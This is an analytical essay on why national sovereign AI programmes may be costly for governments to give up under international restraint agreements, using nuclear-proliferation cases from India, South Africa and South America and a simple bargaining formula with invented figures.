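# How domestic scientific and industrial coalitions raise the price of restraint in national AI programmes

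## National AI programmes and the price of giving them up

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to build or control AI models, computing capacity or both at home. Dozens of governments have started one since 2023, largely because firms in the United States and China make nearly all of the top-ranked models and other countries dislike depending on them. Meanwhile, a number of researchers have come to fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, could do catastrophic harm. Some have drafted international agreements under which states would refrain from building it, and a few of the drafts offer those states something in return. How much a government would want in return depends on what it believes it is giving up, and may also depend on who at home would lose income, jobs or standing if the programme ended.

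### What a programme contains and whom it pays

Computing power is the expensive part of a national AI programme. It requires data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Many programmes also pay for a national model. Some countries train one from scratch, but more start from a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) a foreign firm has published, and train it further on text in their own languages. The budget also covers gathering and cleaning that text, salaries, and procurement, the purchases that ministries and public bodies make from the suppliers they favour. In November 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for a European preference in public procurement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as part of a French attempt to rely less on American and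 Chinese technology.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of such projects and names the participants in each. Two entries in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* show how much the recipients differ. In Abu Dhabi, a government department sponsors a $3.54 billion cloud service for state bodies and regulated industries. Oracle runs it, Nvidia supplies more than 4,000 GPUs, Deloitte handles the implementation, and the local firms Core42 and G42 provide the underlying infrastructure. In Galicia, in north-western Spain, a regional supercomputing centre leads a $97 million project for AI in health. The Spanish science ministry, the Galician government and a European supercomputing body fund the project, and three local universities take part, so anyone who wanted to close it would have to answer to many local institutions.

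CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts land, tax credits, investment by a state-owned company and allotments of computing time as government backing for a project, as well as cash. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts hardware at roughly half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a frontier model and research staff at a further quarter to half. Most states import their chips, so much of the hardware spending goes abroad, while the money spent on salaries is more likely to stay in the country.

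Sometimes the money in a national AI programme is concentrated in one firm, known as a national champion if the government favours it to represent the country in its industry. One example is HUMAIN, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes HUMAIN's emphasis on Arabic models and on independence from American and Chinese products. More often the money is spread across laboratories, ministries, firms and suppliers, and politicians take credit for the result. Those who gain from a programme form a coalition when they act together to keep or enlarge it. A company that sells servers to a supercomputing centre gains from the programme, but it is not part of a coalition until it starts pressing for the next machine.

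### How large the programmes are

CNAS found a single sovereign AI project in January 2023. Its index had 139 when it was published in April 2026, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* by Pablo Chavez, one of the index's compilers. By the middle of 2026 it had 184 projects in 67 countries, 41 of them from the first half of that year, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The count rose by 45 after April, so at least a few of the additions must be older projects that CNAS found late. The index excludes the United States and China.

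Infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Nvidia supplies the GPUs in 45 percent of the infrastructure projects, or about 49 projects, a little over a quarter of the index. More than three-fifths of all projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

Spending is far more concentrated than projects are. The Middle East and East Asia account for over 80 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, and two-fifths of the countries back just one project. The spending totals need some care because CNAS combines announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, and cannot consistently tell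 them apart. The threshold for inclusion is also low, at $2 million of public money for an infrastructure project with a disclosed budget and $250,000 for a model or dataset.

Announced national commitments vary as widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) reports that Britain has committed £500 million to a Sovereign AI Unit. Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025) puts India's national mission at about $1.14 billion, while Chatham House reports that South Korea announced $75 billion in June 2025. In many of the 67 countries, then, any coalition that exists has formed around a computing centre or a language model rather than a serious attempt to develop frontier AI.

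### Why anyone would pay for restraint

Restraint is a state's verifiable commitment not to develop frontier AI, or to stop below an agreed level. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted one possible version in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, or their equivalent, outside sites monitored by inspectors.

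Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement has to cover states that are well behind today, because they could catch up if only the leaders stopped. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, the next closest country would probably need a couple of years. But the states that are behind have the least reason to sign, since they would accept inspectors and give up the chance to compete while the leaders keep what they have already built. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions in reserve. Cullen O'Keefe's Lawfare essay "Chips for Peace" similarly ties the regulation of frontier AI to a promise to share its benefits, and Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit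 Sharing* that sharing could make losing a race seem less harmful.

Some doubt that such a bargain is possible. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because the nations that have powerful systems stand to gain faster science, new medicines and immense wealth. This amounts to a claim that no plausible compensation would match what a state gives up.

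### The value of the option

In economics, a seller's reservation price is the least they will accept. If a family would sell their old boat for £4,000 but no less, their reservation price is £4,000, whatever price they advertise. For a government asked to restrain its AI programme, the reservation price is the smallest benefit it would accept in return.

A government that accepts payment to end its national AI programme gives up the option of continuing it. That option is worth the chance of reaching the frontier multiplied by the value of being there, minus the cost of trying. Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts its chance at one in twenty, values success at $200 billion and expects to spend $8 billion on the attempt. The option is then worth $2 billion. If the chance is really one in fifty, the expected gain falls from $10 billion to $4 billion, half the cost of the attempt,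 and a government that believed this would give up the programme without any payment.

For most countries the chance does look small. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. According to CNAS, the models that other countries have trained from scratch all "lag far behind the frontier". About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), against 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but a fortyfold difference strongly suggests that these models are less capable.

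Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They put a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at three to five billion dollars, though that figure relies on a consultancy. Meanwhile, better algorithms halve the computing needed for any fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build last year's model, and at a falling cost, but it may never catch up with the frontier.

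The value of being at the frontier is the hardest of the three to estimate. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and general access to the more widely used of the two returned only on 1 July. A country with its own frontier model would have had a substitute, while one with decent data centres and a downloaded open-weight model would have had a partial substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this second kind of capacity costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The calculation should therefore include only the extra value of the frontier over this cheaper fallback.

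A limit on AI training might rule out more than frontier models, depending on where it is set. CNAS lists a South Korean national model, A.X K1, that uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice what the draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would allow. A looser agreement would allow such a model, so the government that paid for it would have less to be compensated for.

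### A high price for a small chance

On these numbers, most governments should accept little in return for giving up their AI programmes. Chatham House says that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* dismisses full self-sufficiency as too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible. Yet every country that had a sovereign AI project in 2023 has since added more, and about 70 percent of the new projects in the first half of 2026 came from countries already in the index. This suggests that even governments with a small chance of success would not give up their programmes lightly. It doesn't prove that they would demand a lot in return, since nobody has made them an offer and many of the new projects could continue under a mild form of restraint.

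Perhaps the capability is worth that much. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, paid for a rival system. If a government expects to be cut off at the worst moment, its own frontier model could be so valuable that even a slim chance of getting one is worth a lot.

The government may also misjudge its chances of catching up. Ministers seldom know the odds, so they ask experts, who tend to run the laboratories and firms that would make the attempt. These experts can sincerely overestimate the odds, because people who have given their careers to a project usually believe in it. In the invented example above, an adviser who estimates a one-in-fifty chance as one in twenty raises the price of giving up the programme from nothing to $2 billion.

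The other possibility is that the estimates are fair and the losses fall on people with influence. A payment to the treasury does not compensate the director whose institute closes or the national champion that loses its contracts. If such people can sway the minister, the minister may refuse an offer that would leave the country as a whole better off. Much writing on AI sovereignty leaves this out. Singh and Sengupta, for instance, model the state as a single planner who divides a budget between data, computing, models and cultural fit, with no laboratories or ministries that have interests of their own. Finke (2026) does consider such interests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, where he expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would loosen the limits, regardless of that condition's intent.

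All of these could be true of the same government. A foreign negotiator would find them hard to tell apart, because in each case the minister asks for a lot and talks about national security.

There is no direct evidence of this price, because no state is known to have taken a negotiated payment to forgo frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The closest case is the United Arab Emirates' partnership with the United States, in which the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. That deal enlarged the UAE's programme, so it is almost the opposite of a payment to stop.

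The evidence is indirect. Some of it is historical and concerns the laboratories and ministries behind nuclear weapons programmes, a few of which governments abandoned. Some is theoretical and comes from models of bargaining between two sides when one is internally divided. For the AI programmes of 2023 to 2026, there are budgets, public statements and lobbying records, along with outside analysts' published assessments to compare with government claims. Governments have also paid weapons scientists, laboratories and firms to take up other work, and the record of those efforts is the most relevant to whether paying such groups changes what they ask for.

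## Historical evidence: laboratories and ministries behind nuclear programmes

The political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) argued in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* that in some countries the scientists and officials who ran a nuclear weapons programme greatly affected how hard it was to stop. Decisions to build or give up nuclear weapons are usually explained by security. On that view, a state wants the bomb because a rival has one, and does without it when it feels safe or when a nuclear-armed ally promises to protect it. If only security mattered, the difficulty of stopping a programme would depend on the threat, and the people running it would make little difference.

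### The domestic politics model

Sagan compares three explanations for why states seek or reject nuclear weapons. In the security model, foreign threats drive the decision. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of standing, like a national airline, and governments want or reject it according to what they think a modern state should have. In the domestic politics model, a programme goes ahead because it serves particular people inside the state, whether or not it serves the state as a whole.

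Three groups recur in the case histories he draws on. The first is the nuclear energy establishment, including officials in state laboratories and at civilian reactors. The second is units of the armed forces, often in the air force but sometimes naval officers who want nuclear propulsion. The third is politicians in countries where a party or the public strongly favours the bomb. A programme is likely to thrive when these people form a coalition strong enough to control the government's decision, which they may do through political power or because ministers have to rely on them for information.

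The process tends to start with scientists in a state laboratory, who propose a weapon because the work is technically exciting and brings in money and prestige. They then look for a sponsor in the armed forces whose duties give him a reason to want it. Together they try to shape how ministers and legislators see the costs and benefits by describing foreign threats in extreme terms, promoting sympathetic politicians and lobbying for more spending. If this works, they win broader support in the government or parliament. Sagan took this sequence from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons during the Cold War. Applying it to a country's first bomb extends it to a different situation, since the superpowers already had large arms industries and had long since decided to be nuclear powers.

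Foreign threats still matter in this model, mainly as opportunities for people who already want a nuclear programme. Sagan describes nuclear programmes as "solutions looking for a problem", and a rival's test gives supporters a reason that ministers will accept.

### Coalitions for and against

Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, helps identify who might want a programme to end. She sorts governments by the economic interests that support them. A liberalising coalition draws on banks, exporters, central banks and skilled professionals, who gain from open trade and foreign investment. An inward-looking coalition draws on firms that compete with imports, state employees, politicians who rely on state enterprises for patronage, and sometimes the armed forces or radical religious movements. Solingen argues that liberalising governments are more likely to accept binding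 limits on nuclear weapons.

Her explanation begins with the losses a nuclear programme imposes on people outside it. From the 1970s, governments that refused full inspection of their nuclear sites lost some of their access to foreign markets, capital and technology. A firm that wanted to import advanced computers would normally have ignored nuclear policy, but it had good reason to care when the policy threatened its supply. Liberalising politicians had their own reason to want the programme gone, because the nuclear complex was one of the expensive state bureaucracies they hoped to cut. Such a bureaucracy protects what economists call rents, which here are the income, budgets, posts and prestige that people receive because the programme exists.

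A liberalising government should be willing to accept little in exchange for restraint, since it sees little value in what it is giving up. It may still ask for more. Solingen points out that such governments can get better terms from foreign lenders by warning that nationalists are waiting to replace them, which she calls "reverse conditionality".

*Security, Technology and Ideology* (Abraham, 1993) compares the defence industries of Brazil and India, including their nuclear sectors, from 1945 to 1989. Abraham calls them "strategic enclaves", meaning industrial sectors that make strategic goods and are separated from the rest of the economy in both location and technology. He found that the enclaves did better when they had links with civilian technology, either because their products had civilian uses or because a civilian programme gave them cover. The long-run survival of an arms-producing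 establishment depended on how far the state owned it.

An enclave also makes it hard for outsiders to check what its scientists claim. According to a chapter from the Hoover Institution, as India's specialised agencies for atomic energy, defence research and space expanded, they increasingly shaped science policy and drew it away from the universities. That left fewer independent experts qualified to contradict the agencies.

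### India, 1964 to 1974

In Sagan's view, India best fits the domestic politics model. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, two years after fighting a war with India. If security had determined India's response, one would expect it either to have rushed to build a bomb or to have pressed hard for a nuclear power's promise of protection, but it did neither. American intelligence had estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon within four or five years, but the first test came in 1974. Indian officials rejected the idea of a guarantee from any single power because it would compromise the country's non-aligned status, and they publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible.

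A long argument inside the Indian government followed the Chinese test. The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building an arsenal, partly because he thought the estimated cost of $42–84 million was excessive. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for the ability to build one. He claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months and that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million.

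Bhabha's figure left out the reactors, the plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and the cost of taking scientists off development projects. Leaving out the reactors is perhaps defensible, since India wanted them for electricity anyway, but leaving out the scientists is harder to defend because India had few of them and they could not do both jobs. Solingen cites a far more pessimistic expectation, that a weapons programme would take three-quarters of the total outlay of India's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. The figures probably cover programmes of different sizes, but a minister facing such a range would have badly needed an expert he could trust, and Bhabha, the leading expert, was seeking the money himself.

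If the $42–84 million estimate covered the same arsenal as Bhabha's, a prime minister who believed Bhabha would have valued the option of building it at least $21–63 million more than one who did not, even with the same threat from China. This would have raised India's reservation price, so any foreign government that wanted to pay India to abstain would have had to offer that much more.

Shastri was not convinced, and he rebuked legislators who quoted Bhabha's figures in debate. He did not agree to build an arsenal, but he compromised with the commission and with supporters of the bomb in his own Congress party by approving a secret project that would allow India to set off a "peaceful nuclear explosion" within six months of a political decision. Governments then used that term for nuclear blasts intended for engineering. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who directed the study, later wrote that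 it must have taken great persuasion to get the prime minister's agreement.

Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, then cancelled it. He opposed Indian nuclear explosives under any name. This is hard to explain with the domestic politics model, because Sarabhai held the same post as Bhabha and his organisation stood to gain the same money and prestige. Evidently, we cannot infer what the head of a laboratory wants from the job alone.

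After Sarabhai died in 1971, the commission's pro-bomb scientists began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. They allied with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the shaped explosives that compress a bomb's core. Gandhi approved a nuclear test at secret meetings in early 1974, and it took place on 18 May.

Nobody knows why Indira Gandhi agreed to India's 1974 nuclear test. She asked no questions at the meetings about it and never explained her decision, so Sagan has to infer her motives from the circumstances. The strongest evidence is probably that the armed services and the defence and foreign ministers had no say. The government never asked the services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. By one account the defence minister learned of the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. K. B. Lall, a former defence secretary,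 reasoned that "if it was a defense project, there should have been some discussion". No steady programme of weapons or further tests followed, and the government had not prepared for Canada to cut off nuclear assistance, which it did at once.

Gandhi needed good news. The country was in a long recession, there were riots in several regions, her party had split, and her support had fallen to a record low. In polls taken in June 1974, 91 percent of literate adults knew about the explosion, and 90 percent of those said they were personally proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test. The polling institute partly credited her crackdown on a railway strike at the same time, while Sagan thinks the test mattered more. Either way, the rise doesn't show that popularity was her motive. Gandhi denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she conceded that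 the test "would have been useful for elections".

India's civilian nuclear power industry had overrun its budgets and had safety problems. Sagan argues that it joined the bomb lobby to justify its existence and funding. If he is right, the industry's failures in civilian power helped lead to India's nuclear test.

Even the armed forces seem to have relied on the word of the scientists they are supposed to sponsor. *Strategic Policy-making and the Indian System* (2009), an article in an Indian maritime journal, complains that the services had always accepted the claims of atomic and defence scientists at face value and had put up with the consequences when projects failed. A public quarrel between senior scientists, which had made this trust harder to justify, prompted the complaint.

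### South Africa's mining boards and its six bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and later destroyed them. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion in southern Africa, especially after Cuban troops began building up in Angola in 1975. Sagan shows that the work began earlier, in 1971, when the Atomic Energy Board started preliminary research on the authority of the minister of mines. Its scientists tested a non-nuclear scale model in May 1974, and later that year Prime Minister John Vorster approved a small number of explosive devices and a secret test site in the Kalahari desert.

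South African scientists have said that their country's nuclear programme was originally meant to produce peaceful explosions. The nuclear power and mining industries promoted the idea inside the government because they hoped to use the explosions in mining and wanted to raise their standing in international scientific circles. The design of the first device fits this account. It was too large for an aircraft to deliver, and senior officials in the programme said that nobody had consulted the military about it or considered how big and heavy a usable weapon could be. Armscor, the military's engineering organisation, had to redesign the device after taking over the programme in 1978.

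The strategy for the weapons came later. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal its weapons, perhaps by exploding one over the ocean, hoping to shock the United States into helping. Sagan thinks such a test might well have made American help less likely, and he reads the strategy as an attempt to find a use for devices that already existed.

Sagan also gives a domestic explanation for the end of South Africa's programme. De Klerk became president in September 1989 and at once asked for a report on dismantling the weapons, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. His government took the bombs apart before international inspectors could come and burned the programme's records. Sagan concludes that white leaders feared leaving the weapons to an African National Congress government. The burned records suggest this, but the timing is weaker evidence than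 he implies, because the threat on South Africa's borders was already shrinking when de Klerk took office. The agreement that gave Namibia its independence dates from 1988.

### Argentina and Brazil change course

Argentina and Brazil ran nuclear programmes for decades that could have led to weapons, and then agreed in November 1990 to renounce nuclear weapons. The two countries had not fought each other since 1828. Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by states' concern for security, say the governments recognised that neither was a serious threat to the other. That may explain the agreement, but it doesn't explain why they started the programmes.

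Solingen explains states' nuclear choices by their governing coalitions. Juan Perón, Argentina's president in the early 1950s, built his support on protected national industry and the trade unions, and he wanted nuclear technology as proof of self-reliance. He even announced that Argentina had mastered nuclear fusion, repeating a false claim by Ronald Richter, the Austrian physicist who managed the programme. Perón had relied on the person doing the work to judge its chances of success.

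After a coup removed Perón in 1955, the armed services divided up the state's industrial assets. The navy protected the nuclear programme and controlled it for more than 35 years, under both civilian and military governments. José Martínez de Hoz, economy minister in the military government of 1976, attacked the programme's cost as part of a wider campaign against inefficient state industry. The navy successfully defended the programme, and he eventually lost his job.

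Support for Brazil's nuclear programme changed with the president. In 1954 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, head of the national research council, tried to buy three uranium-enrichment centrifuge systems from West Germany. The interim president, João Café Filho, wanted foreign investment and dismissed him. Nationalist presidents later revived the programme, and one of them, João Goulart, placed the nuclear commission directly under the presidency to make it more independent of the rest of the bureaucracy. In the 1980s parts of the military ran a second, "parallel" programme with weapons applications, and they continued it even after lawmakers drafting the 1988 constitution tried to bring all nuclear work under democratic control.

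Policy changed under Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil, who both introduced drastic free-market reforms around 1990. They renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to mutual inspections, for which the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC. Collor closed what were thought to be nuclear test sites. Menem put the programme in the hands of his director of planning, whose main goal was to privatise it. Sagan adds that the threat to Argentina had not gone away. In 1982 it had lost a war to Britain, a nuclear power, which on a realist view ought to have made the bomb more attractive.

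Economic policy fits the timing of Argentina and Brazil's turn to nuclear restraint better than democracy does. Two generals, Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil, signed the first nuclear cooperation agreements in 1980, and the elected governments of the mid-1980s made only moderate progress. But economic policy does not explain everything. Itamar Franco, who replaced Fernando Collor as Brazil's president in 1992, courted nationalists and the military, yet Brazil's lower house approved the inspection agreements in late 1993 under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries.

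Brazil remained outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Solingen suggests that this may have been a side-payment to the nationalists, meaning a concession to a group that could otherwise block a deal. If so, the concession was small, since Brazil had already accepted inspections. Mostly, though, she describes atomic establishments that lost a political fight because the reformers had become stronger. Her account includes no concession that persuaded the navy or the nuclear scientists to agree.

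### Advice for outsiders

If nuclear programmes depend on people at home, foreign governments can try to influence those people. Sagan warns them not to expect much, since the decisive factors are largely beyond their control, but he suggests several measures. Lenders could deduct the estimated budget of a suspicious research programme from a country's loans, which would give others who wanted the money a reason to object. Outsiders could also give the programme's opponents better estimates of its cost and of the risk of accidents. In India, such estimates would have allowed Shastri's side to answer Bhabha in detail. Where the armed forces can run secret projects, as Brazil's did, foreign governments could encourage stricter civilian control.

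His other proposal is to give the programme's supporters something else to do. For military officers, he suggests roles like Pakistan's in peacekeeping or the Argentine navy's in the Persian Gulf. For scientists and laboratory officials, he proposes help with non-nuclear research, like the "lab-to-lab" cooperation then under way between American and Russian laboratories. He wants these alternatives to offer prestige as well as employment, which makes sense given what the South African atomic and mining industries were seeking. He derives this advice from the model, and only the record of aid to weapons scientists can show whether it works.

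A treaty can also create its own coalition. Sagan observes that the NPT's negotiations and review conferences produced a group of well-placed officials in foreign and defence ministries with a personal interest in keeping the treaty alive. The nuclear powers can make it harder for these officials to win arguments at home. Whenever a nuclear power refuses to ban tests or insists on its right to use nuclear weapons first, supporters of the bomb elsewhere can say that the great powers clearly think such weapons are useful. Officials defending an AI agreement would face the same problem if the leading states kept their most advanced systems while asking others to stop.

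Parts of his advice conflict. An ally that fears invasion may want the United States to keep the option of striking first. Withdrawing that option to help anti-nuclear politicians in one country could persuade another country that it needs a bomb. An outsider has to know which explanation fits a government before choosing a policy towards it.

### How well the model holds up

Realists accept that laboratories and air forces look after their own interests, but argue that those interests settle only the details, such as whether a country builds 500 long-range missiles or 1,000. When an enemy acquires nuclear weapons, they expect people at home to agree before long on the need to respond. In India that agreement took at least ten years, if it came at all. Other cases fit the realist view better. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from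 1954 to 1969 and concludes that an American promise of protection may not have been enough to stop it. The United States may also have needed to threaten to abandon its ally, a purely military form of pressure.

A more basic problem, which Sagan himself admits, is that there is no well-developed theory of when these coalitions form and when they are strong enough to win. Without one, the model can fit almost any outcome, because a coalition's strength can be inferred afterwards from whether the country built the bomb. The model is therefore little help to a negotiator who wants to know what a government will ask for next year.

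A coalition for nuclear weapons can look strong and still lose, as Ukraine's did. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Leonid Kuchma, its prime minister and later its president, came from the Soviet missile industry, and retired officers campaigned to keep an arsenal. Public support for keeping one rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. The domestic politics model would have predicted in 1993 that Ukraine would keep its weapons, but parliament voted to join the NPT in November 1994 and the last weapons had left by June 1996. Sagan attributes this to economic pressure and to the treaty, which had made keeping the weapons look disreputable. Foreign governments were offering Ukraine money at the time.

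When Sagan wrote, some 57 states were running or building reactors, and about thirty could have built weapons quickly. All 57 must have had nuclear scientists with budgets to defend, yet most never started a weapons programme. Having such scientists may be necessary for a weapons programme, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

The case studies cannot settle how much these coalitions matter, because scholars chose them to illustrate the argument. India and South Africa show that scientists can start a weapons programme with little military involvement, but not how often this happens or how much more a government would demand in return for restraint as a result. Sagan criticises realists for starting from a decision and searching backwards for the threat that "must" have caused it. A historian who searches for a lobby in the same way can make the same mistake, because every country with a nuclear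 programme has one.

Comparing many countries avoids some of this. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) uses a dataset that divides the path to a weapon into three stages: exploring the idea, pursuing it and acquiring the bomb. Its hazard models estimate how a factor such as a foreign threat changes the likelihood that a state will enter a stage at a given time. *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) uses two stages: having a weapons programme and possessing weapons.

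Jo and Gartzke found that security concerns and technological capability were important in determining which states had programmes. Security concerns, economic capability and domestic politics helped to explain which states possessed weapons. They nevertheless regard claims about domestic influence on these decisions as much exaggerated. A coalition that depends on a programme can hardly exist before the programme does, so it ought to matter more at the later stage. Their findings offer only limited support for this idea because their domestic variables did not measure coalitions.

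In this literature "domestic politics" mostly means political institutions, above all how democratic a state is. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that regime type made little or no difference to the pursuit of nuclear weapons, as Way and Weeks (2012) noted in a draft of *Making it Personal*. In the published version, Way and Weeks (2014) found that personalist regimes, where one leader faces few constraints, were significantly more likely than other regimes to pursue the bomb. This finding may still fit the domestic politics model, even though an unconstrained dictator has no need to please his laboratories, because a leader who consults almost nobody may also be easy for a few determined scientists to persuade. Gandhi, although an elected prime minister, made her decision in much the same way.

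None of this tests Sagan's model directly. India was a democracy and South Africa excluded most of its people from voting, yet both countries' atomic energy bodies pushed for nuclear explosives. A country's democracy score does not measure how much political influence its laboratories have. A proper test would need data on each nuclear establishment's budget, staff and access to the head of government, in the countries that abstained as well as those that went ahead.

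Even then there would be few cases. When researchers at PNNL, an American government laboratory, checked a forecasting model against Singh and Way's categories, they had to run it on past years because so few states were in any stage of proliferation at the time. With so few cases, the evidence can fit several explanations. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb*, for example, finds that sensitive nuclear assistance from more advanced states is an important determinant of who gets weapons. Even a determined coalition may not get far if no one abroad will supply what it needs.

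### Where AI programmes differ

The Indian and South African atomic bodies worked for the state, and each stopped work on one man's order, Sarabhai's in India and de Klerk's in South Africa. Much of the money in AI is private, so a government that agreed to restraint would have to forbid firms from doing work they could fund themselves, and the firms' investors would join the laboratories and ministries in objecting. A firm with its own capital also has less to lose when state funding ends. If Abraham's finding about ownership applies to AI, a state-owned champion such as Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN should outlast a private laboratory that loses its government contracts. The evidence for that prediction is weak because it comes from the defence industries of only two countries.

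AI also has a large civilian market, while nuclear explosives have hardly any customers outside the armed forces. This should make an AI coalition easier to compensate. An engineer who can no longer train frontier models can work on smaller ones, or on medical software, without changing profession, whereas a bomb designer has fewer alternatives. But the market also brings in supporters that nuclear programmes never had, such as companies that expect to use the models and cloud providers that expect to host them.

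Firms that depend on foreign trade may also be more likely to support AI programmes than nuclear ones. In Solingen's cases, exporters and banks turned against nuclear programmes because these put their access to foreign markets and technology at risk. A national AI programme usually increases that access by bringing in foreign chip makers and cloud companies as partners, so outward-looking firms are likely to be part of the coalition behind it. An agreement that attached trade penalties to frontier development could lead some of them to leave the coalition, much as American nuclear legislation did from 1976.

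Supporters of a nuclear weapon may have to win approval only once, because the weapon remains useful for decades. A frontier model falls behind within a year or two, so its developers have to keep asking the ministry for new chips and more money. Each request gives the finance minister a chance to refuse, but it also keeps the developers lobbying, often with a disappointing last model to explain. India's nuclear power industry turned to the bomb when it could no longer justify itself by the electricity it produced, and an AI laboratory whose models nobody buys would have a similar reason to appeal to national security.

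## Bargaining theory: how a coalition changes the price

The nuclear cases show that scientists and officials can keep a programme going, but not how much they add to the price of ending it. A simple formula helps by separating the programme's value to the country from its value to the people who earn their living from it.

### The price formula

If p is the chance of reaching the frontier, V the value of being there and C the social cost of trying, then continuing is worth pV − C. C is everything the attempt uses up, such as electricity, imported chips and the time of engineers who could be doing other work. A government that cared only about the country as a whole would ask for pV − C in return for restraint, or for nothing if that is negative.

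Now suppose there is a coalition whose members receive rents, r. If a ministry pays an engineer $150,000 when her next best job would pay $100,000, the $100,000 belongs in C because it measures the value of the work the country gives up by having her build AI models. The other $50,000 is rent, which C leaves out because it moves from taxpayers to her without making the country as a whole richer or poorer.

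The government may still care who has the money. Its party may depend on donations from the national champion, or a minister may need the laboratory's goodwill. Let a be the extra political weight that the government gives to a coalition member's income. A dollar of rent then counts as 1 + a dollars to the government when the coalition gets it, and as one dollar when taxpayers lose it, which leaves a net political gain of a. The reservation price becomes

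R = pV − C + a·r

or zero if the sum is negative.

R is the price of restraint when paid as a general transfer, such as debt relief, which goes to the state as a whole. A targeted benefit, such as a research contract for a laboratory that would otherwise close, is designed to reach particular coalition members. The government values each dollar of a targeted benefit at 1 + a dollars, so a targeted benefit of t is enough when (1 + a)t ≥ R.

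That assumes the government can decide alone. If the coalition can block a deal, its members must end up no worse off than before, so t also has to be at least r.

The mark-up is the difference between R, the price a government would accept, and the price it would accept if estimates were unbiased and it gave coalition members' income no more weight than anyone else's.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and dollar amounts are in billions. Let p = 0.02, V = 500, C = 12, r = 4 and a = 1.5.

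The attempt brings in 10 on average and costs 12, so the programme is worth −2, and without a coalition the government would give it up for nothing. A coalition with rents of 4, weighted at 1.5, adds 6 and raises R, the price of restraint, to 4. A foreign government could pay either 4 to the treasury or 1.6 to the coalition, because the home government values each unit paid to the coalition at 2.5 (2.5 × 1.6 = 4). A payment of 1.6 would leave the coalition 2.4 worse off than if the programme had continued, so a coalition with a veto would have to be paid 4.

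Suppose the coalition's experts also supply the government's estimates. They persuade it that p is 0.05 and that C is only 8, perhaps by leaving out the other work its scientists could do, as Homi Bhabha did in India. The programme then seems worth 17, R is 23 and t is 9.2, with or without a veto.

| Invented case, $ billion | What the programme seems to be worth (pV − C) | General transfer needed (R) | Targeted benefit needed (t) | t if the coalition has a veto |
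| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coalition | −2 | 0 | 0 | no coalition to object |
| Political weight only | −2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Inflated estimates only (a = 0) | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Political weight and inflated estimates | 17 | 23 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

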